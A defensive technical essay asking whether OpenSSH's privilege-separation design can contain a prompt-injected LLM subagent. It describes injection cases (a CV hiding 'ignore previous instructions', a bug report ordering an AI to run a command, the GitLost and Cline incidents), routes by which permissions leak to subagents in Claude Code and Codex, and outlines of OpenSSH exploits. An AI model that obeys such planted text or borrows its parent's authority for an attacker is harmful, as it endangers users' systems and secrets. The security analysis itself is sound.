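# Privilege separation for LLM subagents: whether the OpenSSH design can stop a compromised subagent from using its parent's permissions

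## Subagents, permissions and prompt injection

Privilege separation divides a program into two parts. One part handles data from strangers and holds almost no permissions, while a smaller part keeps the permissions and acts on request. The best-known example is OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers. Developers now divide AI systems in a similar way, though usually for other reasons. An agent based on a large language model (LLM) starts subagents, gives each a piece of the task, and often shares its own tools, credentials and notes with them. Some subagents read text that strangers wrote. An attacker who takes control of one may then be able to use the parent agent's permissions, and the OpenSSH design is an obvious candidate for preventing this.

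### Agents and subagents

An LLM takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send a message on its own. An LLM agent is an LLM run by an ordinary program, the harness, which turns some of the model's output into actions. The harness builds the model's input, runs the model and checks the output for a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments ("read this file", "run this command"). It carries out the call, appends the result to the input and runs the model again, until the model produces an answer with no tool call. At each step, the model can take into account only what fits in its context window, a limited stretch of text that holds the instructions, the user's request, and the calls and results so far.

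Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, write one step of this cycle as a function:

agent(c, E) = (T, r)

Here c is the agent's context, and E is the set of inputs that have just arrived, such as a user's query, a tool's output or a document from a database. User queries and tool outputs therefore reach the model by the same route. T is the set of actions the agent takes next, and r is its reply in ordinary language. T includes messages to other agents as well as tool calls, so passing text to another agent counts as an action. T and r are then added to the context, and a round ends when T is empty.

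The harness of a coding assistant at a small software company might give it a shell that can run any command on the developer's machine, write access to the company's code repository, a tool for sending mail, and a deployment token, which is a secret string that lets anyone who has it put a new version on the live servers. If a stranger files a bug report with forty pages of logs attached, the assistant could read all of it, but it will more likely spawn a subagent to do so.

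The assistant (now the parent agent) spawns a subagent by making a tool call whose main argument is a plain-language description of the task. The harness then starts a second model run with its own context window. The subagent reads the report, makes whatever tool calls it needs and writes a final answer, which the harness returns to the parent as the result of the original call. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, the parent sees only this final answer and none of the intermediate steps.

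The usual reason for using a subagent is to save time and money. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains that every file an agent reads stays in its context window, which slows its responses and raises the cost. The Claude Code documentation therefore recommends a subagent for any side task that would flood the main conversation with search results, logs or file contents.

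*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) distinguishes between subagents that receive all of their parent's memory, a selection from it, or none. Memory here means the information an agent keeps or retrieves for later use. The tools and credentials a subagent starts with vary in much the same way from one product to the next.

### Prompt injection

The stranger's bug report might contain a page of genuine error messages followed by a line telling any AI system that reads it to run a certain command and put the output in its summary. If the subagent obeys, it has fallen for a prompt injection, which is text that makes an agent reading it follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence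 in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model approves it.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs it. The fix for SQL injection is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the user's data separately, so the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. David C argues that LLMs offer no place to apply such a fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as data. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, label the untrusted passages, or run a detector over them, but these measures try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David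 C concludes that prompt injection may never go away in the way SQL injection largely has.

That is a judgement about current models, and better training could make successful attacks rare. Rare successes are still a problem for security, because a stranger can keep filing bug reports with different wording and needs only one to work. A cautious designer therefore treats the subagent as compromised, meaning under an attacker's direction, and assumes that all its outputs and requests are hostile.

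An attacker who cannot change the user's instructions or the harness has to put text in something the system will read, and anyone can write a web page, an email or a bug report. These are long and mostly irrelevant to the main task, so a parent agent delegates them to subagents to save context. This concentrates hostile text in the subagents, which might be a good place for it if they held little worth stealing.

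### Privilege, ambient authority and the confused deputy

A privilege is permission to do something that the system would otherwise refuse, such as reading a private file or publishing a release. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out the classic rule for granting privileges in its section *Basic Principles of Information Protection*. Under this principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The rule is mainly meant to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. In an example from the same section, an airline's reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, but the airline may withhold the power to print a list of reservations, so that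 a police request for a passenger list goes to the right level of management.

The rule seems easy to apply to the bug report, since reading and summarising a text requires neither a mail tool nor a deployment token. But an agent's job is seldom so definite in advance. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation in agent systems as any action outside the minimal set that the user's query requires, and they concede that this set is often unknown beforehand. A subagent investigating a crash may have good reason to open the source code or run the failing test. Whoever configures it has to guess which permissions it will need, and granting too many causes fewer complaints than granting too few.

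Often nobody guesses, because the operating system supplies the privileges by default. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) use the term ambient authority for authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". To open a file on a Unix system, a program supplies the file's name but no credential. The system checks which account the program is running under and either opens the file or refuses. They compare this to a world where doors have no keys and open only for approved people.

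*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) compares two Unix commands that both copy a file. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives cp two file names. To open those files, cp needs the power to open any file the user might have named, which means all of the user's files. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the shell opens both files and passes them to cat already open, so cat needs access to nothing else. In practice, cat still runs with all the user's authority, because the system gives it to every program the user starts. The same is true in the coding assistant's shell, where each command runs with the developer's permissions, whether the idea for it came from the developer, the model or a line in a bug report.

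Ambient authority also makes possible the third problem, which is named after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). At Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use, so the staff had given it permission to write to its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

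The user could not write to the billing file directly, but the compiler could, and did so on the user's behalf. A confused deputy is a privileged program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and could not express which it was using for which file. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a file and grant access to it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not supply one for the billing file without having access to it.

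The classical confused deputy problem can be solved because the compiler is a fixed program. It receives the name of the debugging file in a known place, so a programmer can attach the right authority to that place. A parent agent receives requests from its user, facts from its tools and a summary from its subagent as one run of text, with no such places. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies for this reason, and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do, mainly with safeguards that contain no LLM.

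### Inherited and borrowed authority

Suppose, then, that the bug report has compromised the subagent. How much harm follows depends on the answers to two separate questions.

The first is what the subagent can do with the things it holds. If the harness gave it all of the parent's tools, it can change the code, deploy the change and mail the company's secrets to the attacker by itself. This is inherited authority, meaning permissions, credentials or context that the subagent itself has because its parent had them. Context counts because a subagent that starts with a copy of the parent's conversation also has any passwords or customer details in it. *GitLost* (Levi, 2026), a report from the security company Noma, describes a single agent that failed in this way. Somebody with no account in an organisation could post a crafted issue (GitHub's word for a bug report or request) in one of its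 public repositories, and GitHub's agent would disclose data from the private ones. The agent could not have disclosed that data if it had been able to read only the public repository.

A subagent can also try to get the parent to act for it. Even without tools, it still writes a report, which might state that the crash comes from an outdated component and that the fix is to run an installation script from a certain address. If the parent has a shell and takes the advice, the attacker's script runs with the developer's permissions, although the subagent never had any. This is borrowed authority, an effect that the subagent obtains by getting somebody more privileged to use their own permissions. The parent is the confused deputy. Ji and colleagues likewise list instructions in messages between agents separately from unauthorised tool calls by an untrustworthy agent, as a different line of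 attack.

Security researchers made nearly the same distinction long before LLMs. Miller and Shapiro say a program has permission to do what it can do directly, and authority to do anything it can bring about, including through others. In their example, a program called Alice may read the system's password file, but a program called Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file but not permission.

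An auditor can look up Bob's current permissions in the access table. His authority is harder to determine because it also depends on how Alice behaves. The access table alone gives only a worst case, in which Bob can bring about anything Alice can do. To set a tighter limit, the auditor must know how Alice behaves. The auditor can read Alice's code if she is a short program, but if she is an LLM, her behaviour depends on the text in her context window, some of which Bob writes.

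Ending inherited authority therefore need not end borrowed authority. Removing the subagent's tools changes its row in the access table, but the parent keeps its own permissions and still receives the subagent's report, since otherwise it would have no reason to spawn the subagent. Miller and Shapiro remark that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege could mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. A subagent with no tools has the least possible permission but may still have far more authority than it needs.

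A compromised agent can borrow permissions even from a process that doesn't use an LLM, as an incident at Cline, the maker of a coding agent, shows. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company set up an automatic workflow in December 2025 in which Claude, Anthropic's model, read each new issue on GitHub and could run shell commands. Any GitHub user could open an issue. The workflow could read the repository and write to issues, but it could not push code. However, it shared a cache of stored files with the nightly job that built Cline's releases. An attacker who controlled the issue reader could overfill the cache until GitHub discarded the legitimate files, then plant altered ones under the names the nightly job used. The job would then load these files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials.

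On 17 February 2026 someone used one of those credentials to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed up for about eight hours and installed a second, harmless program on users' machines. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* lists the intruder as unknown and this chain of events as reported. If that chain is right, the agent that read strangers' text never held the publishing credential, but reached it through files it shared with another program that did.

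David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This works well for a subagent reading a stranger's bug report, which should be able to do no more than the stranger could. But the parent then reads what the subagent wrote, and a compromised subagent writes what the stranger wants. Followed strictly, the rule would strip the parent of its shell, repository access, deployment token and mail as soon as the subagent's report arrived, and the parent could no longer fix the bug. To keep those powers, the parent needs some restriction on what the subagent can ask of it. OpenSSH provides that restriction between two ordinary programs with a short, fixed list of requests.

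## How OpenSSH separates privileges, and the argument behind it

OpenSSH's server program, sshd, waits for connections from other machines, checks who is connecting and gives each user a command line. It needs root, the Unix account that can read and change everything on the machine, to read the password database, prove the server's identity with a secret key and start programs under other people's accounts. It cannot simply give up root after the login, because the two sides may replace their encryption keys during a session, and the server then has to use its secret key again.

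In early versions, a single process did all of this for each connection. It also decrypted, decompressed and parsed whatever the client sent, so one programming error in the parsing code could give a stranger control of the whole machine. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) aims to reduce the amount of code that runs as root without taking any function away from users. It argues that confining the whole server from outside, with rules about which operating-system calls it may make, would not be enough, because such rules don't account for whether anyone has logged in. The rules would have to permit everything a logged-in user may do, so an attacker who took over the server could do all of it without a password.

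### Two processes and a socket

A process is a running program with its own memory, and Unix stops one user's processes from interfering with another's. A process can fork, creating a second process that starts as a copy of itself. When a client connects, sshd forks a process to handle the connection. This process keeps root's powers and becomes the monitor. It creates a pair of connected sockets, which form a private two-way channel between processes, and forks again to create the worker, which the 2003 paper calls the slave.

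The worker then gives up its privileges. It first makes an empty directory the root of its file system, so every file name it uses from then on refers to something inside that directory, where it can't create anything. It then switches to a user and group ID that nothing else on the machine uses. The root directory has to change first because only root can change it. The worker now has little more than its end of the socket and the network connection to the client. It starts reading what the client sends only after completing these steps.

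The change of identity also stops the worker from signaling the monitor or attaching a debugger to it. Workers for different connections share the same unprivileged identity, but Unix marks a process that has switched away from root so that only root can signal or debug it. A compromised worker therefore cannot take over the worker handling somebody else's login.

### The list of requests

When the worker needs something that requires root, it sends the monitor a message over the socket. The message starts with a 32-bit length and an 8-bit request type. Most requests are for information, such as whether a password is correct. In a capability request, the worker asks for access to something it cannot open, and the monitor returns an open file descriptor, the handle through which a Unix process uses a file. The worker can then use that file but cannot open any others. Similarly, the cat command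 in Miller and Shapiro's example could do its job with two files that the shell had already opened. A change-of-identity request lets the worker continue the session under the account of the user who has just logged in.

The monitor looks up each request in a dispatch table, which links the type number to one function and to the conditions under which the worker may ask. These are the main entries before login:

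| Request | Condition | The monitor's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MODULI | Once | Numbers for the key exchange, from a file on the server |
| SIGN | Once | A signature made with the server's secret key |
| PWNAM | Once | Whether this user exists and may log in |
| AUTHPASSWORD | After the user name | Whether the password is correct; a yes completes the login |
| KEYALLOWED | After the user name | Whether this user may log in with this public key |
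| KEYVERIFY | After the user name | Whether the user's signature is valid; a yes completes the login |

Provos and colleagues describe the monitor as a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a few states and accepts different inputs in each. At the start it accepts only the MODULI and SIGN requests. After the key exchange it accepts only a user name, and then the requests that check passwords and keys. A separate table of requests applies once the user has logged in.

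If the worker sends a request that the current state does not permit, the monitor terminates, which ends the connection. It does not try to guess the intended request, or return an error and let the worker retry. An attacker can connect again but has to start from the beginning.

### One login

Suppose a developer logs in to a server with a password. The client and the worker first agree on an encryption key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which two parties derive a shared secret from numbers they send in the open. The exchange needs suitable starting numbers, which the server keeps in a file. The worker cannot open files, so it requests the numbers from the monitor.

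The client also has to check that it has reached the right server and not an impostor in between. The server has a host key for this, with a private half that only root can read and a public half that clients can know. The worker computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of all the values the two sides have exchanged and sends it to the monitor, which signs it with the private half. The client then checks the signature against the public half.

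From here on the connection is encrypted. The client sends the developer's user name, and the worker passes it to the monitor, which looks it up, stores it and returns whether this user may log in. If the name is invalid, the protocol continues as usual but every attempt to authenticate fails. If it is valid, the monitor checks the password the client sends against the password database and returns yes or no.

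The monitor also records the result of the password check, and it starts a process for the developer only if that record shows the check succeeded. The worker cannot declare a login successful, so an attacker who takes over the worker gains nothing by skipping the check.

Some login methods use a challenge, a fresh random value to which the user must compute the right response. The monitor creates and remembers this challenge, although the worker could generate a random number itself. MIT CSAIL's *Privilege separation in OpenSSH*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, explains that the check depends on the challenge being fresh. If the worker chose it, an attacker could reuse an old challenge with a response recorded during an earlier login.

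### Using a key without holding it

Provos and colleagues say that no request to the monitor should export sensitive information such as a signing key. The worker should ask the monitor for a signature instead, even though giving it the private host key would save a request. Someone who stole the key could pose as the server from any machine for as long as the key stayed in use, even after the developers had fixed the bug that let the attacker in.

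Each signature covers one hash, and therefore one exchange of values between a client and a server. The worker still chooses the hash, and the monitor cannot check which connection it came from. As MIT CSAIL point out, an attacker could use a compromised worker to get a signature for a different connection and pose as the server to that client. But the attacker could not store up signatures for future connections, because each one involves fresh random values. Before login, the dispatch table also limits each worker to one signature. The attacker can therefore still use the key, but only during the attack and for one connection at a time.

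The other requests are limited in the same way. A compromised worker can test a password but cannot read the password file, and it can look up a user name but cannot list the users.

### After the login

Once the developer has logged in, the worker needs the developer's permissions, but Unix has no portable way for a process without root privileges to change its identity. OpenSSH therefore replaces the worker. The old worker saves the session state (the encryption algorithms and keys, the packet counters, any data still waiting and the compression state), sends it to the monitor and exits. The monitor forks a new process, which takes on the developer's identity and loads the saved state.

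The new worker has all of the developer's permissions and no others. An attacker who has logged in as the developer gains little by exploiting a bug in the worker, because they can run any command as the developer anyway. The worker still needs the monitor to produce new signatures when the encryption keys change. It also needs the monitor to open a pseudo-terminal, the device that carries keystrokes and output between the network connection and a shell. The monitor does this as root and passes the file descriptor to the worker.

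This handover is the only time the monitor takes a large amount of data from the worker, and the worker might be compromised by then. The monitor leaves most of the data for the new worker to unpack, so a corrupted package cannot damage the monitor. The compression library's state was harder to hand over because it was spread over many pieces of memory that referred to each other by address, so Provos and colleagues put these pieces in memory that the worker and the monitor shared. They also considered a design with no handover, in which the first worker would keep encrypting and decrypting while a second one ran the user's shell. This design would have needed a third process and more copying of data, and they expected it to add little security except on servers that restrict which commands a user may run.

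### The evidence in the 2003 paper

Provos and colleagues counted about 26,000 lines of code in OpenSSH and the outside libraries it uses, and found that 67.7% ran without privileges. Excluding the libraries, the share was 75%. The monitor was only 900 lines, and most of the other privileged code handled authentication and cryptography.

Adding privilege separation to OpenSSH meant changing about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and writing about 3,000 new ones. On a laptop of the time, an uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds with separation and 0.767 without, and sending a 10 MB file took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989. Both differences are smaller than the variation the paper reports for each measurement. Separation adds so little time because files and keystrokes never pass through the monitor, which handles only short, infrequent requests.

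The paper then goes through five earlier errors, each of which had let an attacker become root. Three of them worked without a login:

- an integer overflow in a function that processed network packets
- a memory error in zlib, the compression library
- an error in the code for challenge-response authentication

The other two, an off-by-one error in the channel code and a bug in Kerberos ticket passing, needed a valid account. With privilege separation, an attacker using one of the first three would have controlled a process with no access to files and no special identity, and one using either of the last two would have had only the permissions of their own account. The zlib case is the most persuasive, because no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found an error in an external library. Some of the errors were unknown when the separation was designed, so it was not built around them.

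Containment here means that the attacker does not become root. The attacker still runs code on the server, and Provos and colleagues write that this code could open network connections to nearby machines that trust the server's address, gather information about the system, or use up memory and processor time.

"Preventing Privilege Escalation" also uses the line counts to predict that two thirds of future errors will not lead to root, if programming errors are spread fairly evenly through the code. The paper calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis, and the assumption is weak. Code that parses complicated data from strangers probably has more exploitable errors per line than code that compares two strings, and an attacker can reach it more easily. That would make the split more effective than the line counts suggest, and all five past errors were on the unprivileged side. But five errors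 are a small sample, and a line of privileged code matters more to an attacker than a line of the worker's code.

### Changes to the design since 2003

OpenSSH still uses the same basic design, and most later changes have made the separation stricter. The developers removed the shared memory for compression in 2016. According to MIT CSAIL, they did so because compressing data before login was undesirable on cryptographic grounds and the code for sharing the memory was complicated enough to have bugs of its own. Once they stopped using compression before login, there was no compression state to hand over.

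In 2003 the worker and the monitor were two copies of one program. A forked process starts with a copy of its parent's memory, including any secrets the program doesn't erase. In May 2024, OpenSSH's *Splitting sshd* announced the aim of putting all privileged code in a completely separate executable from the unprivileged code. Two months later, OpenSSH's *release 9.8* split the server into a small program that listens for connections and a second one, sshd-session, that handles each connection. According to FreeBSD's copy of the release notes, version 9.8 also removed support for disabling privilege separation, which had already required changing the code.

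OpenSSH 10.0 (2025) moved its user authentication code into a third program, sshd-auth. The code that strangers can attack before logging in now runs in an address space "entirely disjoint" from the code for the rest of the connection.

Two releases in 2026 tightened the boundary further. OpenSSH's *release 10.4* (2026) introduced stricter checks on the session state that passes between the processes. It also made the server stop if it cannot turn on the Linux sandbox, which adds operating-system restrictions. Earlier versions logged the failure and continued. OpenSSH's *release 10.5* (2026) rejects public keys of a forbidden type before parsing them, which reduces the code that an unauthenticated client can reach. It also limits how often a client can make the server sign with each host key when requesting proof of all of them. The newest version is 10.6p2, from November 2026. Debian's *Accepted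 openssh 1:10.6p2-1~bpo13+1* (2026) shows that Debian was still packaging it on 3 December.

### Flaws that separation did not contain

The serious flaws of recent years have mostly been in the privileged code, because an error in the worker no longer gives an attacker root. This does not mean that the privileged code got worse.

OpenSSH 7.0, released in August 2015, fixed two errors in how the monitor handled PAM, a framework that lets administrators plug in different login methods. The first was a memory error that a compromised worker could trigger inside the monitor. The second was that the monitor accepted a user name from the worker when PAM started up, when it should have used the one it had already stored. An attacker who controlled the worker and had an account on the server could first give the monitor the victim's name, then give PAM their own name, pass the check with their own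 password, and log in as the victim.

An attacker could exploit the 2024 flaw, CVE-2024-6387, without compromising a worker. The server gives each client a limited time to log in. When the time ran out, a signal interrupted the privileged process and ran code that wrote a log message and exited. If the process was rearranging its memory at that moment, the logging code could corrupt the memory, and an attacker could use the corruption to take control of the process. The 9.8 security notice, reproduced in *openssh: upgrade 9.7p1 -> 9.8p1* (Quaresma, 2024), describes a successful attack on 32-bit Linux systems that took six to eight hours of continuous connections on average and could give the attacker root. Damien Miller (2024), in *Announce: OpenSSH 9.8 released*, suggested switching off the time limit as a stopgap, although this makes it easier to tie up the server.

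Mark Dowd found the original error in 2006. According to Solar Designer (2024), in *Re: Announce: OpenSSH 9.8 released*, a later change brought it back. The dispatch table did not prevent the attack, because a client could trigger the vulnerable code without making a request, by waiting until the time ran out. Even a careful audit of the requests alone would have missed the error.

Another weakness lasted because it affected few systems. Provos and colleagues noted in 2003 that separation has to end at login on systems where one process cannot pass an open file to another. As a result, according to the version 10.6 release notes (OpenSSH, October 2026), the process that serves a logged-in user still ran as root on a few old platforms, and could make certain network connections that the system would have refused to that user. OpenSSH disabled the two features involved on those platforms and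 plans to drop support for them.

Errors in the check itself are harder to prevent by design. OpenSSH's *release 10.3* (2026) fixed one involving certificates, which list the names a key's holder may log in under. In an unusual configuration, a comma inside a name could cause a false match.

A much worse one came to light in November 2026. Alpine Linux's *Security advisory* (2026) warned that anyone who could reach an affected server might log in without knowing a password, on the first attempt and every time. Unix systems store a hash of each password. For an account that should not accept any password they often store a single asterisk, which no real hash can equal. Özgün Kültekin, who reported the flaw, traces in *sshole* (2026) how three reasonable decisions combined to defeat this:

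1. In 2012 the developers of musl, the system library that Alpine Linux uses, made its password-hashing function return an asterisk when it failed, so that programs would treat the failure as a wrong password.
2. Later that month they made the function fail on passwords longer than 256 bytes, so that nobody could tie up a server with enormous ones.
3. In 2016 OpenSSH began to hash the submitted password even for accounts with no stored hash, because a quick refusal had told strangers which accounts existed.

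If someone sent a password of 300 characters for such an account, the function failed and returned an asterisk. This matched the asterisk stored for the account, so the server let them in. The attack also needed another account on the machine with an ordinary password, and it did not work on systems that check passwords through PAM. Kültekin found the attack by having AI agents build sshd in many configurations and try about 17,600 odd logins.

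OpenSSH released a workaround within a day or so of learning about the flaw. In the announcement, reprinted in *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released* (Hansteen, 2026), Damien Miller says the release was hurried because AI agents had recently rediscovered other bugs within hours, so keeping a flaw secret for long mainly helps attackers. *Hackers Exploiting 'SSHole' Authentication Bypass in OpenSSH* (Arghire, 2026) reported that botnets and cryptocurrency miners were exploiting the flaw by 9 November.

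OpenSSH's *Release Notes* (2026) fairly place the root cause outside sshd. But the 2003 design gives the password check to the monitor. In this case, the worker sent a permitted request at the right time, and the monitor checked it against its own records but gave the wrong answer. Privilege separation cannot protect against this kind of failure because the monitor makes the decisions.

### The argument in five premises

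Provos and colleagues do not set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but the design depends on five premises:

- Premise 1: the worker holds no authority beyond what its task needs.
- Premise 2: the worker can reach further authority only through the monitored channel.
- Premise 3: every request belongs to a small fixed set that the monitor can check against facts it holds itself.
- Premise 4: reading the worker's messages cannot change what the monitor is trying to do.
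- Premise 5: a permitted request with the worst possible arguments does only tolerable harm.

If all five premises are true, an attacker who controls the worker can do only tolerable harm. Premise 1 deals with inherited authority, and the other four deal with borrowed authority. Under Premise 2, the attacker can gain more power only by sending requests to the monitor. Under Premises 3 and 4, the monitor refuses every request that is off the list or contradicts its records, and nothing the worker sends can change that. Some hostile requests will still pass every check, but under Premise 5 they do little damage.

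OpenSSH meets Premise 1 by confining the worker to an empty directory under an unused identity before login, and by giving it only the user's own permissions afterwards. It can be this strict because parsing network packets requires almost nothing from the rest of the machine, whereas a subagent often needs files and tools to be useful. In the original design, the worker can still open new network connections, although it doesn't need to.

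Premise 2 depends on the operating system, which keeps the two processes' memory apart and enforces the file permissions. Provos and colleagues assume that the system calls are secure. An attacker with a working Unix kernel exploit could leave the empty directory and become root without sending the monitor anything. The premise would also fail if the worker could write to a file that a privileged program later trusted, which is how the attacker in the Cline incident is thought to have reached the publishing credentials.

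The dispatch table supplies the fixed set of requests in Premise 3, and the monitor's own records supply the facts: the stage of the login, the stored user name, the challenge and the result of the last check. In the 2015 flaw, the monitor took one of those facts from the worker instead. In the November 2026 flaw, the monitor had the right facts but compared them incorrectly. Signing meets the premise only in part, because the monitor can check that this is the worker's first signature request but not what the hash stands for. A request in ordinary English would be even harder to check because it has no type number to look up.

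For OpenSSH, premise 4 is too obvious to need stating, and the 2003 paper does not mention it. The monitor reads a number and runs the corresponding function, and it treats a password only as a string of bytes to compare, even if the password spells out an order. The worker's data can redirect the monitor only through a programming error, such as the memory error of 2015. Developers can look for such errors and fix them, and they have less code to search because the monitor is 900 lines long. The 2024 race condition shows that an attacker may also reach the monitor's code without sending it a message. When the monitor is an LLM, however, text in its input can change what it does without any programming error.

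As for Premise 5, most of the requests give an attacker little that a stranger could not get by connecting normally. Anybody can try a user name and a password. After login, a compromised worker can ask for a terminal, but the user was entitled to one anyway. The signature is the main exception, and the design limits the damage by keeping the key in the monitor and tying each signature to a single exchange. OpenSSH can keep the worst case small because the worker never needs to request anything very powerful. By contrast, a coding assistant's subagent may need its parent to change the code or publish a release, and the harm from such a request depends on what is in the change.

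## Tools and context that a subagent receives when it is spawned

Before login, OpenSSH's worker is confined to an empty directory and has little more than two open connections. Under Premise 1, a subagent should likewise start reading the stranger's bug report with only the authority it needs to read it. Most agent harnesses instead give a new subagent roughly what its parent has, and the developer has to remove what the subagent doesn't need.

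### Default tools in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes the rules for Claude Code subagents as of November 2026. A developer defines a type of subagent in a file that contains its name, instructions and a description of when to use it. The file may also list tools. If it doesn't, the subagent inherits the main conversation's tools, except those that two filters remove.

The first filter removes a few tools for steering the session, such as those for asking the user a question or ending the conversation. The second applies to subagents that run in the background while the parent continues, which is the default. It limits the built-in tools to a fixed set that still includes the shell, file editing and web access. The subagent also keeps every tool from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services such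 as mail or a database. The filters therefore protect the session from the subagent but hardly limit what it can do to anything else.

A developer can narrow the set with an allow list, a deny list or both. Claude Code applies the deny list first and then looks for the allowed tools among those that remain, so a tool on both lists is gone. Write P for the parent's tools, F for the filtered ones, D for the deny list and A for the allow list. The subagent then gets

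C = (P − F − D) ∩ A

and if the developer sets no allow list, it gets P − F − D. The lists deal in whole tools. A deny entry for one shell command, such as pushing code, removes the entire shell from the subagent. To block only that command, the developer has to write a rule in the session's settings, and the rule then binds the parent as well.

If the developer later connects a mail service, a subagent with only a deny list will receive it, but one with an allow list won't. Saltzer and Schroeder advised in 1975 that access should be based on permission rather than exclusion, for much the same reason.

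Some settings also add tools. Enabling persistent memory gives a subagent the tools for reading, writing and editing files, so that it can keep notes. A subagent's definition can also connect it to MCP servers that the main conversation doesn't have. This can improve security because the parent never has those tools, but it means the subagent's tools may not be a subset of the parent's.

The Agent SDK, a library for building agents on top of Claude Code, has the same default. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a definition without a tool list inherits every tool available to subagents. The SDK's allowed_tools setting lists the tools that can run without approval, but despite its name, tools missing from it remain available. In Anthropic's example, a session lists only the file-reading tool, but Claude Code still approves shell commands and edits because the session runs in the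 mode that skips approvals.

The tools a subagent receives depend largely on which type the parent picks. Claude Code has two built-in types for research, Explore and Plan, which cannot use the tools for writing or editing files. But if the parent doesn't name a type, it gets a general-purpose subagent with every tool available to subagents.

### Permission modes that override the subagent's own

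A tool list determines which tools a subagent has. The permission mode determines which of its calls go ahead without a question to the user. A definition can set a mode, but the parent's mode decides whether that setting counts:

| Parent's mode | What the subagent runs in |
| --- | --- |
| bypassPermissions (almost no prompts) | The parent's mode |
| acceptEdits (file edits need no approval) | The parent's mode |
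| auto (a classifier model reviews actions) | The parent's mode |
| plan (explore and propose, with edits held for approval) | The parent's mode |
| default (asks) or dontAsk (refuses instead of asking) | The mode in its definition, with exceptions for bypassPermissions and auto |

Subagents inherit plan mode so that a parent can't delegate work to avoid having its plan reviewed. But they also inherit permissive modes. If the developer has turned off permission prompts for the session, a log reader won't ask before acting, even if its definition requires it to. Anthropic warns that subagents may behave with fewer constraints than the main agent, and that inheriting bypassPermissions gives them full, autonomous access to the system.

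Under the last row, a subagent can have more freedom than its parent. A parent in default mode has to ask before each edit, but it can spawn a subagent whose definition sets acceptEdits, and that subagent edits without asking. This violates attenuation, the rule that delegation may only narrow authority. The developer presumably chose the setting, so an outsider can't cause this alone, but the parent model chooses when to spawn that type of subagent. Since version 2.1.267, Anthropic has blocked the worst case, in which a definition turns on bypassPermissions under a parent that isn't already in that mode.

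Permissions granted to a subagent can also extend to its parent. When a background subagent needs approval, the question appears in the main session. If the user's answer lasts for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies it to the main conversation too. A user who wants to stop a log-reading subagent from asking the same question repeatedly may widen the parent's permissions by accident.

Subagents can spawn other subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. Anthropic recommends withholding the tool that spawns agents from a reviewer that should stay read-only. This suggests that a read-only subagent with that tool could start a child that can write. A developer can't prevent this by limiting which types of agent the subagent may spawn, because Claude Code ignores such a limit in a subagent's definition.

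### Codex and OpenClaw

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also gives a subagent its parent's settings by default. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a subagent runs under the parent's current sandbox policy, the operating-system limits on what its commands can access. A developer can define a custom agent with a stricter policy, such as read-only, but any field the definition leaves out comes from the parent session, including the sandbox mode and the MCP servers. luna-shi, who traced the spawn call through Codex's source code, found that Codex builds the subagent's configuration from the parent's working directory, sandbox, approval policy, permission profile and shell environment policy before it applies a role.

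When Codex spawns a child, it also reapplies the choices the user has made during the session, even if the custom agent's file sets something else. These include --yolo, an option that turns off approvals and the sandbox, so a read-only setting in the file is only a default that the user's earlier choices can override. However, Codex subagents can't spawn further agents unless the user raises the limit, so by default a read-only reviewer can't create a more powerful child.

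OpenAI's API lets developers adjust even less. OpenAI says that in its multi-agent beta feature, subagents share the request's model and available tools.

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat programs. The project describes its subagents as isolated by default, with a separate session and an optional sandbox. OpenClaw withholds the session tools from subagents. Cai and colleagues list four such tools, which list sessions, read their history, send messages to them and spawn new ones. A subagent keeps everything else, including the shell, the file system, the browser and all installed plugins.

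### The bug-report reader's tools as sets

Suppose the coding assistant's mail and deployment tools come from MCP servers, and its subagent only has to read and summarise the stranger's logs.

| Set | Members |
| --- | --- |
| P, what the parent holds | read, edit, shell, mail, deploy |
| N, what the role needs | read |
| C, what Claude Code gives by default | read, edit, shell, mail, deploy |
| P ∩ N, what the role needs and the parent can give | read |

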